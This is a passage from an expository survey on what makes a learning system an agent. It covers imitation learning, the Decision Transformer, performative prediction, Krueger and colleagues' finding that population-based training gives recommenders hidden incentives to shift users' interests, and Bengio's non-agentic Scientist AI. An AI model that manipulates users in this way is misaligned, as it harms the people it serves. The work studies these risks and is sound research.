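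Ross and colleagues tested this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Training on more of a human expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, ordinary imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations included no examples of getting free. Policies trained with DAgger learned to get free because their own mistakes put such situations into the training data.

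A reinforcement learner could also have discovered that standing against a wall brings no reward. In practice, learning from consequences differs from learning by imitation in that nobody has to know the right move already.

DAgger makes the difference harder to state because it is supervised learning, with a correct action for every example, yet the learner's outputs influence which examples it receives. An effect of outputs on later training inputs therefore doesn't separate the two kinds of learning. DAgger gives no credit for an action's consequences. It corrects each action against the expert's, and only the expert needs to know where the action leads. On the instrumental view, its policies are still not agents.

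### Asking for a high score

Plain imitation of mediocre records produces mediocre play. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, got better play from such records by labelling each step with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, receives the sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions, and learns to predict each action from what comes before it.

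To use the network, an engineer enters the total reward she wants as the first return-to-go. The network outputs an action like those associated with that return in the training records. The program carries out the action, subtracts the resulting reward from the return-to-go, and runs the network again to get the next action. In a small demonstration, the network was trained on random walks between connected points, with a penalty for every step before the goal. When the program entered the highest possible return at each point, the network produced the shortest paths, although the training data included no expert demonstrations.

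Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer on four Atari games with CQL, a form of Q-learning for fixed records, and with behaviour cloning, which is plain imitation. They used 1 per cent of the experience that a DQN program had gathered in training. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
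|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The averages come from three runs, and the Breakout scores varied so much that the lead there is uncertain. The method did badly at Qbert, but on the other three games a network that learned only to predict actions roughly matched a strong reinforcement learner. Selective imitation may be part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues found that, on simulated robot tasks, imitating only the best-scoring share of the records often worked about as well, if one knew how large a share to use.

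On the instrumental view, it is unclear whether the Decision Transformer is an agent. Its training data include the return-to-go, which is how much reward followed an action, and Butlin accepts similar information as enough in the case of Monte Carlo control. But he also requires the learning to have the function of promoting reward, and this training promotes accurate prediction of good and bad moves alike, so a user who asks for a low score should get poor play. The network has learned which actions go with which results, and the user supplies the preference for a high result. The network combined with a standing request for high scores is therefore a better candidate for agency than the network alone.

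The Decision Transformer also misses some consequences that Q-learning would find. In the two-step example, a2 leads from s1 to s2, where a4 brings a reward of 10, while a3 brings an immediate 1. Suppose every recorded episode with a2 continued with a useless action, for a total of 0, and the only episodes with a4 began in s2. A Q-learner would pass the value of s2 back to a2. The Decision Transformer's training data contain no episode that starts in s1 and earns 10, and the best recorded return from s1 followed a3. Combining the good parts of different episodes is called trajectory stitching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats the lack of it as the method's central limitation and covers later variants, QDT and Elastic DT, that take this into account.

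### When a model takes its own choice as evidence

A model that perfectly predicts what an expert will do can still act badly when it uses those predictions to choose its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The box the expert opens in these records always contains the prize.

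The model predicts the expert faultlessly. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 and, once the expert has chosen, predicts a prize with certainty. But if the model itself now makes the choice, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and again predicts a prize with certainty. The real chance is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Writing θ for the location of the prize and a for the box opened, they distinguish two probabilities:

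P(θ = a | a) = 1

P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2

The first expression is correct for someone watching the expert. The "do" in the second marks a choice made without using what the expert knows, so the choice is not evidence of where the prize is. A model has to use the second expression for its own actions.

A longer test used a slot machine with five levers. The best lever paid out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert knew which was best and pulled it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If a model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that the lever is the best, relative to any one of the others, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the lever then doesn't pay out, those odds are divided by only 0.75/0.25 = 3, so even a losing pull doubles them. In three sample runs of twenty pulls, this model settled on the best lever once and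 on a wrong one twice. When the model treated its pulls as its own choices, it tried more levers and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs.

The Decision Transformer can make a related error. If high scores in the records came mainly from games against weak opponents, requesting a high score makes the network play as if its opponent were weak. Ortega and colleagues conclude that conditioning on a desired return does not work in general.

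Standard reinforcement learning treats an action as something the learner sets, and learns only from what follows it. Supervised learners can also be trained to keep their own actions apart from evidence about the world. In a method Ortega and colleagues describe, the model takes its own action during training, the expert then reveals what it would have done, and the training program corrects the model's prediction of the expert. This resembles DAgger but fixes a different fault. DAgger helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion persists however good the predictions are. The method needs an expert who is present, and recorded demonstrations generally can't replace one. The problem does not arise where the observations reveal the hidden facts anyway, as they would if the boxes were transparent.

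### Predictions that change what they predict

A supervised learner can influence its later inputs even when it doesn't control a car or play a game. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, traffic forecasts change traffic, and share price forecasts affect trading and therefore prices.

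If predictions are performative, the data distribution depends on the parameters θ of the model in use, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ). The usual response is to retrain the model whenever the data shift. If retraining eventually stops changing the model, the model is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best predictor for the data it brings about. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it brings about itself.

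Their example of biased coins illustrates the difference, with numbers added here. Each coin has a feature X, which is +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, but the true probability is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so the prediction influences the coin. Trained on tosses from before anyone made predictions, the model gives the +1 coins a 70 per cent chance of heads. Once it is in use, they land heads 74 per cent of the time. Retraining raises the prediction to 74 per cent, and the coins then land heads 74.8 per cent of the time. With further retraining, both figures converge on 75 per cent, the stable point.

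The optimal model predicts heads with 83.3 per cent probability, but the coins land heads only 76.7 per cent of the time. Overstating the probability lowers the model's error because it makes the coins more lopsided and so easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model.

The difference between stability and optimality comes close to the distinction that the instrumental view draws between agents and other learners. Retraining takes each new batch of data as given, so it can arrive at a stable model without choosing predictions for their effects. Finding an optimal model requires taking those effects into account, and Perdomo and colleagues note that any such problem can be restated as a reinforcement learning or bandit problem. A stable model can also be a poor one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges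 on the worst model available, measured by each model's loss on the data it brings about.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on performative prediction, reports that repeated retraining can reach stability with neural networks too. It also reviews variants that slow the retraining to prevent large jumps or that protect under-represented groups. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) contrasts performative prediction with models of people who adapt to a classifier to get a better result. Those models specify what the people want, whereas performative prediction only assumes that their response is smooth in certain ways.

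*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) bears more directly on agency. It shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no efficient test can tell them apart. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a system foresaw events or helped cause them. Finding out requires knowing how the outcomes would have differed under other predictions.

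### Recommenders and hidden incentives

A system that recommends news articles can improve its accuracy by getting better at predicting what its users will click, or by changing the users so that their clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates when a learner comes to do the second without anyone intending it. The paper defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve performance, and as hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training.

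The first test was a supervised task with two random numbers to predict, both zero on average. Predicting zero for both is best for the current step. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step, so a learner can reduce its later error by making a larger error now. Ordinary training almost never produced this behavior, because its corrections depend only on the current error, which kept the incentive to reduce later error hidden.

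Adding population-based training, a common method for tuning learners, changed the result. This method trains many copies at once and periodically replaces the worst 20 per cent with duplicates of the best 20 per cent. Copies that happened to make the later task easier did better and were duplicated. With large populations, the learners often made the high prediction, although the measure of error was the same as before.

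In the second test, a reinforcement learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raised the reward in the current round by 0.5, but cooperating raised the reward in the next round by 1. The experimenters set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should have ignored later rounds and defected. Simple learners did defect, but population-based training again often led to cooperation.

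Q-learning without any population also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It mostly repeated its favoured move, so it tended to cooperate after cooperating and defect after defecting. As with the slot machine, the learner's own habit distorted its evidence, making cooperation appear about as rewarding as defection. Its behaviour looked like an investment in the future even though it gave no weight to future rewards, so instrumental learning cannot safely be inferred from behaviour alone.

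Krueger and colleagues simulated a recommender. At each step a user arrives, a small network chooses the topic of the top article, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic at the top always increases the user's interest in it, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the user base became uniform more quickly. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, so it seems only fairly capable learners could take advantage of the incentive.

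The simulation shows that how engineers select among learners can matter even when each learner's own training stays the same. Its designers built in the users' susceptibility, so it doesn't show that real recommenders shift users' interests. The network's individual updates are ordinary supervised learning, but the selection among copies depends on what their outputs lead to. A surviving copy therefore produces some of its outputs because of their later effects, which seems to be enough to make it an agent on the instrumental view. Chan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in terms of degree, writing that predictors increase their agency when they shift users' interests in this way.

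Krueger and colleagues also tried a countermeasure, moving each learner between copies of the environment so that another learner would benefit from its influence. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. Similar selection can happen without any special algorithm. If a company runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks, it may be selecting for influence over users, even if its engineers trained every version only to predict what people would click.

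## Unsupervised learners, language models and the agents built on them

An unsupervised learner is trained without labels or rewards, so it seems even less likely than a spam filter to count as an agent. Butlin leaves this kind of learning aside, but his instrumental view is easy to apply to it.

### Clustering and anomaly detection

The clustering program that sorted emails around five centres used a method called k-means. Suppose a bank runs it on six card payments, of 2, 4, 6, 20, 22 and 24 euros, and asks for two groups. The centres start at 2 and 4. Only the first payment is closer to 2 than to 4, so the other five form the second group, and the second centre moves to their average, 15.2. The payments of 4 and 6 are now closer to the first centre and switch groups. The averages become 4 and 22, no payment switches again, and the program stops. K-means reduces the total squared distance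 from the payments to their nearest centres, in this case from 984 to 167 and then to 16.

K-means meets the first condition of the instrumental view, because what it has learned now leads it to put a new payment of 7 euros in the lower group. It fails the second because the payments stay the same however the program groups them, so it gets no information about what follows from an output. Inside the program, each move of the centres affects the next grouping, but k-means never makes a move for the sake of a later one. Suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle 10 wide and 2 high, and the centres start in the middle of the two long sides. The program stops at once with a total squared distance of 100. Grouping the points by left and right would reduce the total to 4, but the program would have to accept a larger total first, which k-means cannot do.

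The bank can turn the result into an anomaly detector by flagging any payment more than 5 euros from both centres. A payment of 13 euros is 9 euros from each centre, so the program flags it. If an analyst only reads the list of flagged payments, the program's output does not affect later payments.

Now suppose the bank lets the program block the payments it flags. Thieves test which amounts get through, and blocked payments disappear from the records the bank uses to refit the centres. Honest customers then start making payments of 28 euros, 6 more than the upper centre. If the program only flagged the first of these, that payment would join the upper group and raise its average to 23.5, and the next payment of 28 would be within the limit. Because the program blocks the payment instead, the centre stays at 22, and the program keeps treating 28 as abnormal however often customers try it.

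The two cases use the same learning method and differ only in the program's permissions. Blocking brings the detector much closer to being an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, because its outputs now affect what it senses later. Blocking makes no difference on the instrumental view, because refitting the centres takes no account of the effects of blocking. It would make a difference if the bank tried several limits and kept the one with the smallest fraud losses, which is the kind of selection that gave recommenders an incentive to influence their users.

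### Active inference

According to active inference, a theory from neurobiology, perceiving and acting both reduce the mismatch between what a system expects and what it observes. Perceiving does this by changing the system's beliefs to fit its observations, and acting does it by changing the observations to fit what the system expects or prefers. On this view, prediction and agency are much more closely related than Butlin's contrast suggests.

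*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of that name to define agency by three criteria. An action must rest on the system's beliefs and desires, it must follow rationally from the system's model of the world, and an observer must be able to trace it to those internal states. The systems represent desires as a probability distribution over observations, in which preferred observations are more likely, rather than as a reward function. They pick the action with the lowest expected free energy, which is low when an action is expected to produce preferred observations or useful information.

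Wilson and colleagues give the example of a maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other, placed at random. The system can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Going left or right traps the system, which then observes the same thing from then on. The system can look only one step ahead, so it cannot work out that the cue leads to cheese. It visits the cue anyway because the cue provides one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

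They measure agency by empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a choice of action can carry about the next observation:

Empowerment = max I(A; O)

A is the action, O is the next observation, I is the information they share, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing between the actions. At the start, left and right both lead to cheese or shock with equal probability, so the system has two distinguishable options and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In the trap, every action has the same result, so empowerment is 0. After the cue, all three actions have different, predictable results, so empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these three cases intermediate, low and high agency.

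One objection is that this admits too much. An engineer can describe a thermostat as believing that the room is at 17 degrees, preferring 20, and switching on the heating to reduce the mismatch. The description makes the switching rational, and anyone can trace it to the thermostat's internal state. If heating and not heating lead to different readings, the thermostat also scores 1 bit, as much as the system at the start of the maze. A defender can reply that a thermostat never acts to find something out. That is a good reply, but it makes seeking information, rather than reducing a mismatch, the mark of an agent.

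Empowerment also seems to measure a situation more than a system, because the same system scores 0, 1 or 1.585 depending on where it stands. Wilson and colleagues point out that if one counts only the actions a system would choose given its preferences, a system that always wants cheese has an empowerment of 0, since it always does the same thing. They also note that in a widely used software version of the maze, where the observations include the system's position, empowerment is at its maximum from the first step. Empowerment is useful for comparing how much control a system has at different moments, but deciding whether the system is an agent requires a separate test.

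### Training on the next word

A language model in training reduces its prediction error in only one of these two ways. The training program changes the model's parameters to fit the text, and the model cannot change the text. Suppose a sentence ends in "mat", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.25. Its loss on that word is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. An adjustment that raises the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to about 0.69. The training program then moves on to the next word of the original text, even if the model had given "sofa" a higher probability than "mat".

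When people use the model, a program picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The outputs now become inputs, forming a closed loop. Butlin argues that this does not make the model an agent. He writes that a system can produce one word for the sake of later words only if its training included the effects of its outputs on its inputs and it has some way of evaluating whole sequences, and next-word training provides neither.

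Some translation programs seem to be a counterexample because they use beam search, which compares several possible sentences before settling on one. Suppose word A has a probability of 0.6 as the first word and word B has 0.4, while the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. A program that picks the most likely word each time starts with A and produces a sentence with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Beam search finds the sentence that starts with B, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the program appears to choose B because of the words that can follow it.

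Butlin replies that the program's output is the whole sentence, which it doesn't select for any effect on later inputs. This depends on counting a sentence as one output, and someone might instead count each word as an output. But the search only looks for the most probable sentence, and programmers wrote the search procedure, so the program did not learn to look ahead.

### Predicting agents and playing them

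The case against Butlin starts from the fact that people wrote most of the training text, usually for a purpose. A model that predicts the moves in records of chess games between strong players has to predict sacrifices whose benefit comes ten moves later. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ideal prediction would mean simulating every process behind a text, including the writer's mind. It concedes that current models are far from this ideal but holds that they simulate many of these processes.

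It also concludes that "language models can do X" means that someone has found an entity, based on a model, that does X, while "language models cannot do X" means only that nobody has found one yet. If that is right, a model that shows no sign of goals under one prompt may still show them under another.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) separates the simulator from the characters it produces, which it calls simulacra. The simulator consists of the model, the program that picks words, and the interface. Suppose a user asks for a conversation between a car dealer and a customer. The dealer's lines push towards a sale and the customer's lines resist it, and the same model produces both. The goals belong to the characters, and the model will continue either character's lines. This fits Butlin's verdict on the model and resembles the case of the Decision Transformer, where the user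 supplied the preference for a high score.

The distinction between playing an agent and being one matters less once the character's words have effects, as when a model playing a swindler can send real emails to victims. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* concludes that the distinction then starts to look "a little moot", which seems right for someone who has to predict or stop the emails. Butlin could still answer, as he did about the supervised copy of DQN, that the writers' purposes explain the model's words only because those purposes shaped the training data.

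A simulated character can also make a mistake that its original would not. A model that continues a doctor's report has learned that such reports state examination results, so it may state a result even though nobody examined the patient. Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this self-delusion with the prize and the frog.

### Rewards for whole answers

After next-word training, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training program makes the words of high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a model gets 30 per cent of arithmetic questions right when it starts with a number, and 80 per cent when it starts by writing out the steps. The first word of the working gets no score of its own, but answers that begin with it score higher on average, so training makes it more likely. Monte Carlo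 control reinforces a first action in much the same way, and Butlin accepts that method as enough for agency.

Benthall and Clark also hold that this stage makes a difference. They argue that chatbots trained on users' ratings of approval or disapproval are "already, by this definition, agents", referring to the classic definition of an agent as a system that acts to achieve goals.

On the instrumental view, whether a system is an agent is less certain when its task is a single reply. If each word is an output, early words can have instrumental value. But Butlin treats a translated sentence as one output. If a whole answer is also one output, and the next question is unrelated to the last, then choosing an answer is like pulling the lever of a slot machine, and he generally denies that systems making such choices are agents. He needs a principled way to say what counts as one output.

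Longer tasks avoid the problem. When a model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, the environment responds between its outputs. However one counts those outputs, if the reward depends on whether the program works in the end, training can favour running an early test because of the information it provides.

### The loop around the model

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. To build a language-model agent, developers write a program that sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a command, for example to search the web or edit a file. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the task is done. This loop does not change the model's parameters, although the model may adapt to what is in the record.

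*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an agent as a system with a goal, a memory, an interface to its environment, and a "policy generator" that works out courses of action while the system runs. A language model without memory is not an agent under this definition, and neither is a robot that follows a fixed path.

The rewards and the loop therefore matter to different tests, and a system can pass one and fail the other.

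| System | Instrumental view (Butlin) | Goal, memory, interface and policy generator (Foster) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word model alone | No | No |
| Next-word model in a loop with tools and memory | Generally no | Yes, if it can pursue the goal |
| Model rewarded for long tasks, then used for single replies | Yes | No |
| Model rewarded for long tasks, in a loop with tools and memory | Yes | Yes |

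The second row includes the word "generally" because Butlin describes a route to agency that doesn't require rewards in training. A chatbot might predict how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluate the resulting conversations, and choose its reply on that basis. What it learned from next-word training would then serve as its model of the environment, as R-Max's tables do.

Foster's definition is strict about systems whose behaviour is fixed in advance. DQN with frozen parameters seems to fail it, because its network already assigns a move to every screen before the game begins. Foster admits that a language model's parameters are just as fixed in use. The supposed difference is that a language model can put together a course of action for goals and tools that its designers never listed. This is a difference in generality, which Foster presents as a continuum from fixed procedures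 to open-ended generation. It explains why language-model agents are harder to test than DQN, but it is less clear why a system that plays only one game should not count as acting at all.

### Current definitions of "AI agent"

Lassiter and Bent report in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that the term "AI agent" has no standard definition and that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires language models to "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Benthall and Clark report that NVIDIA lists perceiving, reasoning, acting and learning from feedback.

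These definitions classify simple cases differently. A thermostat independently accomplishes a task on its owner's behalf, so it fits OpenAI's wording. Anthropic's wording excludes thermostats, but also DQN and every animal, because none of them contains a language model. NVIDIA's would exclude a language-model agent that never refines itself. The companies wrote these definitions to describe products, and they are adequate for that purpose, but they can't be used to determine which systems act toward goals.

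The industry uses "multi-agent system" even more loosely. Benthall and Clark note that the term often means a program that splits a job into several calls to a language model. They compare this to dividing a program into subroutines, and see no reason to think it adds any goals.

Researchers increasingly use scales to assess agency. Lassiter and Bent grade "agenticness" on interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Standards bodies also use scales for autonomy. Wilson and colleagues cite a framework for unmanned vehicles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which measures of autonomy "must encompass many dimensions". They give the example of a robot that manages alone on a factory floor but not in a public square.

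### Measuring goal-directedness

A system might fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

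GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the system's average result, R₀ is the average result of random choices, and R* is the result the system would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, and a model that could build one of 18 cm builds one of 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

The tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, with an error of about 10 per cent each time. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues separately asked the model to find one block's height, recorded its errors, and simulated which towers it would build with errors of that size. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two equal towers, sometimes with random disturbances.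 The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks from three to five.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Longer conversations did not fully explain the drop, because models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one by one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models' order stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

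The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Everitt and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they often invented the environment's responses. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to finish quickly may take too few measurements because it is pursuing that other aim. The main limitation for deciding what counts as an agent is that the method takes a goal as given and measures how fully a system uses its abilities to pursue it. A thermostat would score 1 on keeping a room warm, so the score can be used to rank agents but not to identify them.

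In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, find its way through mazes drawn in text. In one set, the model had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked the way to the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs, so it could do one thing in order to achieve another. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games from its training data. If so, some of its behaviour that looks goal-directed is a habit copied from text.

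They also trained a small separate network, a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The resulting maps were rough but usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the map. A move that looks aimless may therefore be sensible given a mistaken belief, which behaviour alone would not reveal.

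But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer at the places where they had read the maps, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered all layers at once, either at the part of the text that described the maze or just before the answer. The experiment shows that the model's activity carries a map, but leaves open whether the map guides its moves.

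### A predictor kept from acting

If agency comes from rewards for consequences and from closed loops, developers could try to build a powerful predictor without either. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) because they fear that people will lose control of highly capable agents. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities.

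A Scientist AI would explain what people write and do, whereas a language model learns to continue it. Given an advertisement that calls a drug safe, a language model might go on praising the drug. A Scientist AI should take into account the seller's financial motive and separately estimate how likely the drug is to be safe. It could then explain the behavior of agents, including deceptive ones, without imitating them.

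Bengio and colleagues describe several safeguards. The training objective would not depend on interaction with the world, so the system could not improve its score by changing the events it predicts. Users could also ask about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, which would remove any advantage in making self-fulfilling predictions. Because the training objective has a single best solution, they expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the correct probabilities. They want to use the system to help scientists, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and help build more capable AI safely.

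Answers about an imagined world can be wrong about the world in which people use them. A Scientist AI could correctly say how often Perdomo and colleagues' biased coins would land heads if nobody predicted them, but its answer would change how they land. That inaccuracy may be acceptable, though it would be greatest for elections and markets, where people most want forecasts.

The proposed uses also put the predictor back into a loop. If it blocks dangerous actions, it affects which actions other systems propose next, just as the bank's detector affects later payments. Bengio and colleagues write that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments without a reinforcement learner. But a laboratory that runs each suggested experiment and returns the results has built a system that acts to gain information. On the instrumental view, the predictor itself might still not be an agent,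 because its training ignores these effects. The whole product could be one, especially if another program always carries out the action with the best predicted result, which is how R-Max chooses its actions.

Choosing between trained models could make a predictor agentic even if every training run follows the rules. A company that trains ten Scientist AIs and keeps the one whose answers customers like best might be selecting for the ability to influence users, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender. To keep a predictor non-agentic, developers would have to control how they choose between versions as well as how they train each one.

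## Would the system act differently if its actions had other effects?

Butlin decides whether a system is an agent by looking at how it learned. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, instead use a causal test, on which agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The idea, which they take from Dennett, is that an agent acts for a reason, so it would act differently if the reason no longer held.

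Their example of an agent is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. Suppose the firm has no costs and sells 100 − 5P umbrellas at a price of P euros. Its best price is 10 euros, which brings in 500 euros. If customers became more sensitive to price, so that the firm sold only 100 − 10P umbrellas, it would sell nothing at 10 euros. A firm that knew this would cut its price to 5 euros.

Kenton and colleagues contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and the water would run past it. Someone who only watched what the firm and the rock actually do would see each produce the best possible result. This is why they object to identifying agents by how well a goal summarises a system's actual behaviour.

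The test requires that the firm know about the change, because a firm cannot respond to a change it cannot notice. It is less clear what knowing about a change means for a neural network than for a firm.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

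If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. Changing either p or q can make left the better choice.

| p (goes where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Finds cheese by choosing right | Finds cheese by choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
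| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that has learned that q is now 0.1 switches to choosing left. In the last row, the cheese is still usually on the right, but the ice is so slippery that the mouse does best by choosing left and sliding right.

To describe such cases in general, Kenton and colleagues distinguish what happens on one occasion from the rules that govern it. On one occasion, the mouse chooses a side, ends up somewhere, and does or doesn't find the cheese. Each of these has a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule behind it. The three variables are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice (p) and the usual place of the cheese (q).

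Changing a mechanism means changing the rule for where the cheese is placed over many trials, so that the mouse can learn about the change. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left just once, after the mouse has formed a habit of going right, the mouse will go right whether or not it is an agent. If the cheese is on the left nine times in ten for several weeks, the experimenter can see whether the mouse changes its habit.

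Most mechanisms don't respond to each other. Air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, and the ice doesn't become more slippery because someone has moved the cheese. But the mouse's rule for choosing does respond to how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is, which is the first sign that its choice is a decision.

The experimenter can confirm this by making the ice so slippery that the mouse lands on a random side whatever it chooses. The mouse then has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves. If the rule no longer changes when the cheese moves, the mouse had been adapting because of what its choice brings about. Otherwise, something else must be changing the rule.

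A similar experiment shows what the mouse pursues. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. In this model, cheese has no further effect that the experimenter could cut off, so the procedure labels cheese the mouse's utility, the thing it pursues for its own sake.

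Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and utilities correctly if, among other assumptions, every agent always makes the best choice for its goal and breaks ties in the same way, and the experimenter can set each mechanism at will. Real mice don't always make the best choice, and nobody can set every mechanism of a real market. The proof shows that the procedure would find ideally rational agents. The claim that adapting in this way is what makes something an agent is a separate philosophical proposal, which the proof doesn't establish.

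The procedure is still useful for checking designs. Some researchers had proposed making recommender systems safer by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that they would gain nothing from changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model came from. If engineers fitted it to records of earlier users' clicks, those records already contain the effects of recommendations on people's opinions. Had those users been harder to influence, the model would have predicted different clicks, and the recommender would have had a different policy. The recommender is therefore adapting to how people can be influenced, although the usual diagram of the design doesn't show this.

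### One agent or two

Many reinforcement learners have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a simple version in which the system acts only once per episode. Suppose a self-driving car's critic estimates a reward of 5 for accelerating and 3 for braking. The actor accelerates, because its objective is to pick the action with the highest estimate. If the reward turns out to be 2, the critic's score is −(2 − 5)² = −9, and training lowers its estimate for accelerating.

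If the experimenter changes how the car responds to the accelerator, the critic's estimates change, because they have to match the rewards. If the experimenter also holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor's rule stays the same, because the car's response doesn't affect which estimate is highest. The procedure therefore finds two agents, a critic that pursues accuracy and an actor that pursues high estimates.

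If the experimenter records only the action, the state of the car and the reward, the procedure finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both results as accurate descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail. The number of agents thus depends on which variables the experimenter records.

It would be wrong to describe the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its surroundings. The critic's only objective is accuracy, so this description implies that the system has no incentive to influence the car or the reward, but the actor and critic together are trained to do so.

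### The dispute over frozen policies

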